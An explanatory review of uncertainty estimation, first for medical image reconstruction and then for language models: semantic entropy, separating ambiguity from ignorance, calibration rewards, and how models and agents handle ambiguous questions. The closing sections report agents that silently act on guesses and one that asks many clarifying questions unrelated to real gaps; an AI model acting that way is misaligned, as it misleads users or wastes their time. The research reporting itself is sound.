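A wide interval can mean that a large region is slightly too bright or that a small vessel may not be real. Jadhav and French (2026), in *Interpretable Orthogonal Latent Diffusion with Scale-Selective Uncertainty for Medical Image Super-Resolution*, try to distinguish these cases. Their method divides a brain image into small patches and describes each patch as a sum of 128 fixed patterns. The first ten patterns, which account for most of the variation in the training scans, represent coarse structure, and the other 118 represent fine detail.

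The software draws 100 samples and calculates two standard deviations at each pixel, U_c for the coarse part and U_f for the fine part. The risk score is

H = U_f × U_f / (U_c + U_f)

The score is high only if fine detail varies a lot and also varies more than coarse structure. With U_f = 4, the score is 3.2 if U_c = 1 but only 2 if U_c = 4. Dividing both uncertainties by ten also divides the score by ten.

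Jadhav and French tested the score on simulated accelerated scans, where they could separate errors in the patterns the scanner measured from errors in those it skipped. A pixel with a large error in the skipped patterns scored higher than another pixel about 92% of the time. For errors in the measured patterns, the figure was 85%. Fine-detail uncertainty alone gave 88% and 87%, so it hardly distinguished the two kinds of error.

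This is good evidence that the score favours places where the image depends on the prior, but weaker evidence that it detects invented detail, because the errors are measured on the average of the samples, where a missing real vessel counts as much as a false one. In another test, Jadhav and French inserted small edges and blobs into the original images before degrading them. The score located these well, but they were real details that the degraded input no longer resolved.

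Jadhav and French had no scans in which experts had labelled invented detail. They describe H as a way to rank pixels by risk, not as a probability, so a doctor cannot read a score of 3 as a specific probability that a vessel is false.

### Sliders and trees

A principal component is a pattern of change across the whole image. The first component accounts for as much of the variance among the possible images as a single pattern can. If m is the average image, w the component and σ the standard deviation along it, a slider can show

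image = m + t · σ · w

for different values of t. For the coarse pixel, σ · w is (3,−3), so t = 1 gives (8,2) and t = −1 gives (2,8). Unlike the uncertainty map, the slider changes both pixels together.

Nehme, Yair and Michaeli trained a network to predict several components at once, without drawing samples. For a noisy handwritten digit, moving along one component turned a 4 into a 9. The network also worked on microscope images, where it predicted one fluorescent stain from another. Moving along some components made uncertain cells appear or disappear, which would matter to a biologist counting cells.

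A few components may cover little of the range. For faces enlarged fourfold without noise, adjusting the average along five components brought it only about 2% closer to the true image, even with the best settings. For faces with a covered mouth, it came about 16% closer. Images along the slider can also be unrealistic, like the flat pair (5,5).

Yair, Nehme and Michaeli (2023), in *Uncertainty Visualization via Low-Dimensional Posterior Projections*, add a map that shows the user how probable each combination of slider positions is for two components. For a digit with only its bottom rows visible, the map has one peak for a 7 and another for a 9.

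A tree divides the range of reconstructions into groups and gives each group a probability. *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2024) describes a network that produces such a tree, which might have nine images in three branches of three. A branch's probability is the sum of its three images' probabilities, and the branch's own image is the average of those three, weighted by probability. Averaging the three branch images in the same way gives the overall average at the top of the tree. During training, each true image mainly adjusts the branch already closest to it, so the branches come to represent different possibilities.

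With such a tree, a doctor who wants to rule out a large lesion could go from "lesion, 30%" to "large lesion, 6%" without looking through hundreds of samples. But the images near the top are blurred averages. The developer also fixes the number of branches in advance, so a clear scan gets as many as an ambiguous one.

The probabilities in a tree need to be tested separately. On 100 faces, Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli measured the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the branch with the true face, where lower is better. Giving each of three branches a probability of one third would score 1.10. The trees scored 0.9 for colouring grey photographs and for filling in covered mouths, but 1.3 for covered eyes, which is worse than equal probabilities would have scored. This may be partly because the test faces came from a different collection than the training faces.

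### Carrying the range into a measurement

The doctor often needs a number, such as the volume of a tumour. Software can then measure the tumour on every sample and report the average and the spread, so nobody has to look at all the images.

Statisticians have long treated missing survey answers in a similar way. In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s, one fills in the missing answers several times with random draws, repeats the analysis on each completed data set and pools the results. For M results Q₁, …, Q_M with average Q̄, the pooled variance is

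T = W + (1 + 1/M) · B, where B = Σ(Q_i − Q̄)² / (M − 1)

W is the average of the squared standard errors within each data set, and B is the variance of the results across data sets. B/M accounts for the error from averaging only M draws.

Suppose that five posterior samples give tumour volumes of 9, 10, 10, 12 and 14 cubic centimetres, and that drawing the outline adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 cubic centimetre to each. The average volume is 11, the variance within samples (W) is 1, and the variance between samples (B) is 4. The total variance (T) is therefore 1 + 1.2 × 4 = 5.8, a standard deviation of about 2.4 cubic centimetres. Someone with only one reconstruction would report a standard deviation of 1.

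The calculation requires the full set of random samples, because images chosen for variety are useful to look at but can distort an average. In the earlier lesion example, the average lesion size is 0.45 millimetres over all 100 samples but 5.7 millimetres over the three images chosen for variety.

The samples must also be calibrated. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, estimated the amount of fat in chest CT slices from only 15 X-ray projections per slice. They drew 100 reconstructions of each slice, measured the fat in each one and took the middle 90% of the results as an interval. They then used conformal prediction to adjust each end of the interval based on the errors on calibration slices. For comparison, they measured fat on images made from the lower and upper limits of each pixel.

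| Interval for the amount of fat | Share containing the true value (target 90%) | Average length relative to the adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 90% of the measurements | 80% | 0.92 |
| Measurements on the per-pixel limits | 32% | 3.12 |
| Adjusted with conformal prediction | 90% | 1 |

The per-pixel limits gave intervals three times as long that usually did not contain the true value, and conformal adjustment of the pixels did not help. This is probably because fat has an intermediate brightness on CT, so replacing every pixel with its lower or upper limit moves many pixels into or out of the fat range at once. For measurements, it is therefore better to measure each whole image first and summarise the results afterwards.

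Cheung and colleagues can also show the reconstructions whose fat measurements are closest to the two ends of the interval. A doctor can then compare the low-value image with the high-value one and check which part of the body accounts for the difference.

The spread of a set of reconstructions cannot reveal an error that they all share. In a second experiment, on radiotherapy planning, the unadjusted interval for right lung volume contained the true value only 18% of the time. The adjusted interval contained it 93% of the time but was only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the adjustment mostly shifted the interval rather than widening it.

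In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) found shared errors in brain scans too. They trained several copies of each of five networks and measured brain structures in the reconstructed images. The two networks with the highest image quality scores varied less between copies than weaker networks did, but had larger systematic errors in volume. Maps of the standard deviation at each pixel did not show these errors.

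A calibrated interval can also help decide when to stop a scan. In *CUTE-MRI*, Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) simulate a scanner that makes 20 reconstructions after each batch of data and measures the kneecap cartilage volume in each. To calibrate the spread of these volumes, they divide the error by the spread for each calibration patient, then multiply the spread in new scans by a high percentile of these ratios. The scan stops once the resulting interval is narrower than 0.5 cubic centimetres. They report shorter scans than with a fixed acceleration.

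This works because the samples vary more for some patients than for others, which *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) also uses. But the usual conformal guarantee holds on average over patients and for a fixed amount of data. Coverage could be lower for patients with a rare disease, or if the scan stops whenever the spread happens to be small, so developers need to test coverage at the actual stopping point.

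### Evidence from clinicians

None of the papers on these displays shows that clinicians make better decisions with them. Cohen and colleagues tested online workers with pictures of faces. The MRI and CT researchers compared their intervals and maps with complete scans but didn't study the decisions of doctors who used them.

The closest evidence concerns the outlines of organs and tumours. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* studied clinicians who used an uncertainty map to correct automatic outlines on prostate scans. It describes itself as the first study of the effect of such maps in a clinical setting. Its results agree with earlier work in which users found a similar map intuitive and time-saving. These findings suggest that clinicians will accept such displays, but they do not establish that the displays improve outlines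 or treatment plans. Uncertainty about an outline is also a different problem from uncertainty about the image itself.

It is also unclear how well pixel errors indicate medically important errors. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review, found no study that reports a rank correlation between pixel-wise accuracy and radiologists' diagnostic assessments for such reconstructions. A map may therefore predict pixel errors well without identifying the errors that would change a diagnosis.

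A direct test would have doctors diagnose the same cases with and without the display and compare their diagnoses with confirmed results. It would also have to count unnecessary follow-up tests, because a display that includes every lesion with a 2% probability could lead doctors to investigate many that do not exist.

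## Finding the range of answers a language model holds

A language model, like an image sampler, can produce a different output each time it runs, so repeating a question may produce other answers. But differently worded outputs can give the same answer, and answers can differ either because the question is underdetermined or because of gaps in what the model has learned. A model may also repeat one answer every time even though it has learned others.

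### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

For the second step, another language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two answers together only if the probability of implication is above 50% in both directions. "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" would go into one group. "Sterling Holloway, in the 1967 film" implies "Sterling Holloway" but not the reverse, so a strict check could separate them because of the extra detail, even though they give the same answer.

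If p_c is the share of samples in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

If six of ten answers to the film question name Holloway and four name Johansson, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would give 0, an even split between two names 0.69, and ten different names 2.30. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model names Holloway 60% of the time in the long run, about 10% of ten-sample runs will have fewer than four Holloways or more than eight.

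Researchers often use high semantic entropy as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but this can miss errors and flag adequate answers. A model that repeats the same false name has an entropy of zero. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) describes a model whose answers are all adequate but differ in meaning, which gives it the maximum entropy. The film question is prone to this second mistake because both names are correct.

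### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the answer shares alone cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance. Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers and p* the correct ones. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which has two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first part is the entropy of the correct probabilities, which measures ambiguity. The second, Σ p* · ln(p*/p), measures ignorance. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the correct ones and grows as they diverge.

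If a question has only one correct answer, the first part is zero and any split in the model's probability reflects ignorance, which is why semantic entropy works well on unambiguous questions. A model that splits its probability 60 to 40 between two names gives the correct one at most 60%, so its ignorance is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. If only Johansson, the name with 40%, is correct, the ignorance is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. If the question is ambiguous and 60 to 40 is the correct split, the ignorance is zero. The model's samples look the same in all these cases, so no formula that uses only the samples can tell them apart.

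To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated each answer's share by counting how often facts appear together in text. When the question was to name one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. On such questions, existing uncertainty measures were close to random at detecting when a model didn't know the answer. The counts are only a rough standard, because a name can be common in text without being the one most users want. Tomov and colleagues also focus on questions that would still have several right answers after any clarification.

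The film question does allow a clarification, so a user can specify the film and sample again. If the disagreement vanishes, it came from the question. If it stays, the model doesn't know. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, automate this test. A language model writes several clarifications C of the question X, and the model under test answers each clarified version. The entropy of the pooled answers Y then splits into two parts:

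H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

The last term is the entropy that remains once the question is clear, and it measures ignorance. The other term, the mutual information, is how much clarification reduces the entropy. Hou and colleagues use the mutual information to measure ambiguity.

In the following example, 60% of the clarifications specify the 1967 film and 40% the remake. All three models give the same pooled answers, 60% Holloway and 40% Johansson, with an entropy of 0.67.

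| Model | Says Holloway for 1967 | Says Holloway for 2016 | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both casts | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Guesses | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Partly knows them | 80% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The second row also shows a weakness of the ambiguity score. The question is just as ambiguous when the model is guessing, but the score is zero because the model's answers don't depend on the film. The score measures how much the model's answers change with the reading of the question, so it measures the question's ambiguity only if the model knows the answers.

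Nahum and colleagues describe several such failures. Two readings with the same answer add nothing to the score, as with the tallest building in the world. A single reading can produce varied answers, which can inflate the score. The method can also count the model's ignorance as ambiguity, as when a needless clarification of a clear question prompts a different guess. Nahum and colleagues recommend grouping the clarifications and ignoring the answers. This measures the question's ambiguity better, but it doesn't show which readings the model can answer.

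An older approach compares several models instead of several versions of the question. Hou and colleagues imitated it by giving ChatGPT different sets of examples in the prompt. The resulting ambiguity scores were nearly the same for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so they varied the question instead.

### The CircleClar loop

CircleClar, the method that Tang and colleagues devised for estimating which answers a model knows, rests on three requirements for a valid clarification:

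1. It has exactly one answer. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" meets this requirement.
2. Its answer is also a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" is clear but fails, because it asks about another character.
3. Clarifications with the same answer count as one. Calling the snake "Kaa" changes the wording but does not create a new reading.

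If every valid answer has at least one such clarification, there is exactly one group of clarifications for each answer. It should then be possible to go from an answer to its clarification and back again. CircleClar tests whether the model can do this:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, combine the lists and merge answers with the same meaning.
2. For each candidate, have the model write a clarified question to which that candidate is the only answer, without naming it.
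3. Have the model answer the clarified question ten times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears at least six times.

Suppose one list wrongly includes Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the remake. The model might then write the question "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?", answer "Scarlett Johansson" ten times, and so eliminate Murray. The check can't catch an error the model makes consistently, so Murray would stay on the list if the model answered "Bill Murray" every time.

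Tang and colleagues tested the method on questions from AmbigQA and on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a request into a database query. In the request "List the cafés and restaurants with a terrace", for example, "with a terrace" may apply to both or only to the restaurants, and the two readings return different lists. The table shows results for 100 AmbigQA questions that they checked and corrected by hand, and for 96 ambiguous database requests. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of returned answers that are correct and that the model holds) with recall (the share of all such answers that the method returns).

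| Method | Questions, GPT-5.4-mini | Questions, GPT-5.5 | Databases, GPT-5.4-mini | Databases, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74 | 69 | 56 | 49 |
| Hou and colleagues' method, adapted | 64 | 78 | 42 | 48 |
| One request to list all answers | 59 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| Fifty separate answers | 56 | 62 | 36 | 46 |

CircleClar had the best score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and data set in the full study. It was at some disadvantage, because Tang and colleagues tuned the adapted method of Hou and colleagues for each combination but used the same CircleClar settings throughout. But asking GPT-5.5 once for a list worked about as well as CircleClar's whole loop on questions and slightly better on databases. The loop requires 39 calls to the model for just three candidates, plus more to group and compare answers, so on this evidence it is hard to justify for a strong model.

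The loop helps smaller models more because they list more false candidates. In nearly every test, the check greatly improved precision and reduced recall only slightly. On 100 unambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 72 with a single list and 82 with CircleClar, so CircleClar rarely invents extra readings. GPT-5.5 scored between 87 and 89 with every method. On 1,000 original AmbigQA questions, CircleClar with GPT-5.5 scored only 49. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap between scores on the original and corrected questions mainly to annotation errors.

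The number of surviving answers also determines whether the model should abstain, answer or ask for clarification under the rule described earlier. CircleClar chose the prescribed response more accurately than the other methods in most settings. Explaining the rule to the model in the prompt hardly helped. Because the same rule defines the prescribed response, this comparison tests how well a method counts known answers, not whether users are better off. A method can also get the count right with the wrong answers, for example by returning two false names when the model knows two true ones.

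### What repeated samples leave out

On the corrected questions, sampling fifty separate answers from GPT-5.5 recovered 58% of the correct answers it could give, while asking once for a list recovered 69%. Sampling therefore missed some correct answers that the model gave when asked for a list.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied this gap directly, mostly with GPT-4o, an older model. They told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Five other model families also chose particular numbers disproportionately often.

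Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the logarithms of two answers' probabilities is divided by the temperature. For some of the tasks this gap was about 14, while a 70 to 30 split has a gap of 0.85. Reducing the gap from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. Across five tasks, separate samples had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.03 when the model described the whole distribution in one reply. This comparison exaggerates the model's knowledge, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it.

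Opinion surveys are a better test, since the model has to know or guess the results. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions and had it answer each as 100 people of different backgrounds. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the overall distribution directly. In a smaller test, the model gave the same answer in all fifty repetitions for 57% of the combinations of person and question. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in nine tasks from behavioural science. A described distribution is therefore better evidence than pooled samples, but it is far from reliable, since an error of 0.22 is still large.

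### How training narrows the range

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train these base models to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training narrows the range of answers a model gives because raters prefer familiar wording. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

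If several answers are equally good, their analysis predicts that

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the most common answer.

Suppose that a base model gives Holloway 60% and Johansson 40%, and that γ is 5. After training, the odds of Holloway are 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.36 nats, although the model still contains information about both casts. The chance that ten samples would all name Holloway rises from 0.6% to 29%.

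Training on example answers, like training on preference ratings, can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly documented Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the variety in its answers in the first stage, when it learned from examples written by two other models. Another version, which learned from more varied sources, lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety. Sixteen samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers, compared with 1.8 after training.

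Some of this loss is welcome, because better models give fewer kinds of wrong answer. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The rest came from errors that had disappeared.

Narrowing also makes semantic entropy less useful as a warning sign. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after such training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, produce only one group of answers. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't distinguish those the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

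Using several models may not widen the range of answers much. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled fifty replies per request from each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored the similarity of the lists, with 1 meaning identical. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

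These figures overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two replies to the same request share a topic and a style. When they compared replies that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study found 61%, two to three times as high, so some of the convergence is real. Neither study measured how similar people's replies are, and people also often compare time to a river.

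Schaeffer and colleagues also found alternatives among the less common replies. In their own sample, 80.5% of replies to a request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river, but others mentioned a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Rewording the request, for example by addressing the model as a poet known for startling imagery, made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

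Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot fully restore variety. Their evidence is that variety did not return when they suppressed the model's written reasoning. They still asked for one answer at a time in that experiment, so it does not rule out that asking for several at once could restore variety.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a method that changes only the prompt. It asks the model for several responses, such as five, drawn at random from the full distribution, with a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution it gives the most typical distribution, which can contain many jokes. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and separate tests showed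 no loss of factual accuracy.

The probabilities may contribute little to this variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities after the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. A plain list is therefore usually enough to find out which answers a model knows. Asking for probabilities is useful only if they indicate how likely each answer is.

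In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states. The probabilities from Claude 4 Sonnet, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

This kind of match is different from calibration. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the match is to how often an answer appears in text, not how likely it is to be true. Both also differ from the probability that a user means a particular reading. Suppose a model gives Holloway 80% because articles about the snake usually discuss the 1967 film. That could accurately reflect the articles but be a poor estimate of which film users mean, since most of them might have just watched the remake.

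Testing calibration requires knowing which answers are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group many answers by stated probability, find the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, models usually state a confidence between 80% and 100%, and asking them for several guesses with probabilities reduces the calibration error. Asking for a full distribution that adds up to 100% also helped on several data sets, especially with smaller models, but it worsened the calibration of the small model Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad problems.

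### Rewarding a calibrated set

Developers can also train models to state accurate probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for a single answer with a stated confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

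In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend this to a set of different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to suggest three diagnoses for each patient in a medical data set, and compared its suggestions with three samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis.

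| | One answer, sampled three times | Trained to give a set of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct diagnoses | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 55% | 43% |
| Average length in tokens (word pieces) | 1,378 | 510 |

The set contains more correct diagnoses and takes less computation, but its first answer is less accurate, so someone who reads only the first answer would be better off with the model trained to give one.

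On the medical data, adding the confidence reward to training on sets reduced calibration error from 0.13 to 0.02. Puri and colleagues measured this error for the model's stated probability that at least one of its three diagnoses was correct. However, a diagnosis counts as correct if it is on a reference list of plausible conditions, so 80% confidence in a condition means it is probably on that list, and the patient may still be unlikely to have it.

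The confidence reward worked poorly on trivia questions after the researchers removed some of the background needed to answer them. Each question had one correct answer, and fewer than 30% of the model's sets of answers contained it. But the model tended to choose confidences that added up to 100%, which left no probability for an answer it had not listed. The calibration error for the set was 0.44, hardly better than the 0.47 without the reward. It therefore helps to check whether a list with probabilities leaves some for "none of these".

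The reward has a different limitation for ambiguous questions. If the marking scheme accepts both Holloway and Johansson, a perfectly calibrated model gives each a confidence of 100%, because each correctly answers the question as asked. These confidences don't indicate which film the user probably means. To learn that, a model would need training data that record which reading users had in mind.

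## What language models do when a question is ambiguous

A user who asks who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book can get a single name, even though the model may have learned about both films. Asking the model the same question repeatedly may show that it has. To measure how often models give just one answer, researchers give them questions with known ambiguities and count how many replies simply answer, how many state an assumption and how many ask for clarification.

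### The kinds of ambiguity in real questions

Much of this research uses the 14,042 questions in AmbigQA. For each test question, Min and colleagues had two workers search Wikipedia separately and a third check their answers. The workers found one answer for 44% of these questions, two for 24%, three for 16% and four or more for 16%. People overlook readings too, since the two workers' answers to the development questions matched with an F1 of only 61 out of 100.

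Su and Cardie later sorted the ambiguities in these questions into six kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
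| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The United States or Britain |

The snake question belongs with "Who played Annie?" because its answer depends on the version of the film. Min and colleagues used different categories for a sample of 100 questions. The most common problem, in 39% of the questions, was an unclear reference to an event. For example, one person asked in which season of *Grey's Anatomy* Meredith and Derek get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

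People discover the two weddings, like the two Harry Potter release dates, only when they look up the answer. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls this kind of ambiguity knowledge-dependent. It calls ambiguity surface-detectable when it shows in the wording, as in "Who was the president?" A model can respond to a missing year by asking for more detail in general terms, but it has to know about both weddings to ask which one the user means.

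### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which the data set labels 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They also used 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each with only one reading. There were three tests, which they ran with and without relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt:

1. **Answering.** The model answers the question, and the researchers compare its reply with the reference answers.
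2. **Judging.** The model says whether the question is ambiguous and, if so, lists the readings.
3. **Behaviour.** A second model reads the replies from the answering test and labels whether each one answers, refuses or asks a clarifying question.

The table shows the results of the last two tests without the passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked back, ambiguous | Asked back, clear |
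|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |

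Eight of the ten models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity. In the answering test, models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time and rarely asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but even Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding the Wikipedia passages lowered the average rate of asking on ambiguous questions from 1.2% to 0.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

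They describe the overall pattern as "knowing but not showing". The evidence for "not showing" is stronger than the evidence for "knowing". On average, the models called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two groups, and only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

Errors in the AmbigQA labels could explain some of this, because the workers may have missed a second answer to a question labelled clear. But the models also classified 47% of the rewrites as ambiguous, although the workers had written each one to have a single answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

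The behaviour test also has weaknesses. The researchers told the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The label "answered" covers both "Sterling Holloway" and "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016", so the test doesn't show how many replies left out the other readings. The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. For clear questions, the labelling model marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, but it put only 93.4% in the "only answered" category. The evidence that these models rarely asked for clarification is still strong, but differences of one or two percentage points between them mean little.

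Even if the model had asked the user which reading they meant, it would often have answered incorrectly. GPT-4.1 answered only 55% of the rewrites correctly, and it got every rewrite right for just 21% of the ambiguous questions.

### Agents that can stop and ask

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Several 2026 studies test newer models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can ask a question along the way. A wrong guess is worse here because the agent may build hours of work on it.

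How often agents ask varies greatly between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, on average GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's came halfway through, by which point an agent may already have acted on a guess.

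Research agents asked clarifying questions less often. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* had three junior researchers use a research agent for two weeks and reword their requests until the reports satisfied them. Their first requests often lacked a time, place or field (45%), the right technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). The paper then removed the same kinds of detail from test questions and gave the questions to three agents.

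When all such details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of the questions, depending on the data set. It stated an assumption on another 8% to 33% and gave no indication of a problem on the rest. The two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked for clarification on at most 2%. When only one kind of detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked on no more than 10%.

The resulting reports covered much less of what the original questions required, and GPT-5.4's scores fell by 26% to 65%. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Both systems' citations still supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not have noticed the problem.

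This test is somewhat unfair because a question about treating bleeding with that drug is reasonable in its own right, and nothing in it suggests that the user has tonsil patients in mind. Some replies counted as "unaware" may therefore be sensible answers to a broad question. Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than reports without one, but this doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, since the agents may have detected larger gaps more often.

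*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using gaps that an agent cannot reasonably fill by guessing. It contains 300 programming and database tasks, each modified to have three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. One request, for example, was to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only if the question was about one of these gaps. The table shows how many gaps each agent resolved and what share of its questions were about a real gap.

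| Model | Gaps resolved, databases | Questions on target, databases | Gaps resolved, programming | Questions on target, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The GPT models missed most of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on database tasks, but about three quarters of the questions it asked on programming tasks were not about a real gap. Asking such questions is similar to calling a clear question ambiguous, and it wastes the time of whoever has to reply. However, the simulated colleague treated every question outside the list of planted gaps as irrelevant, so some reasonable questions may have been counted as mistakes.

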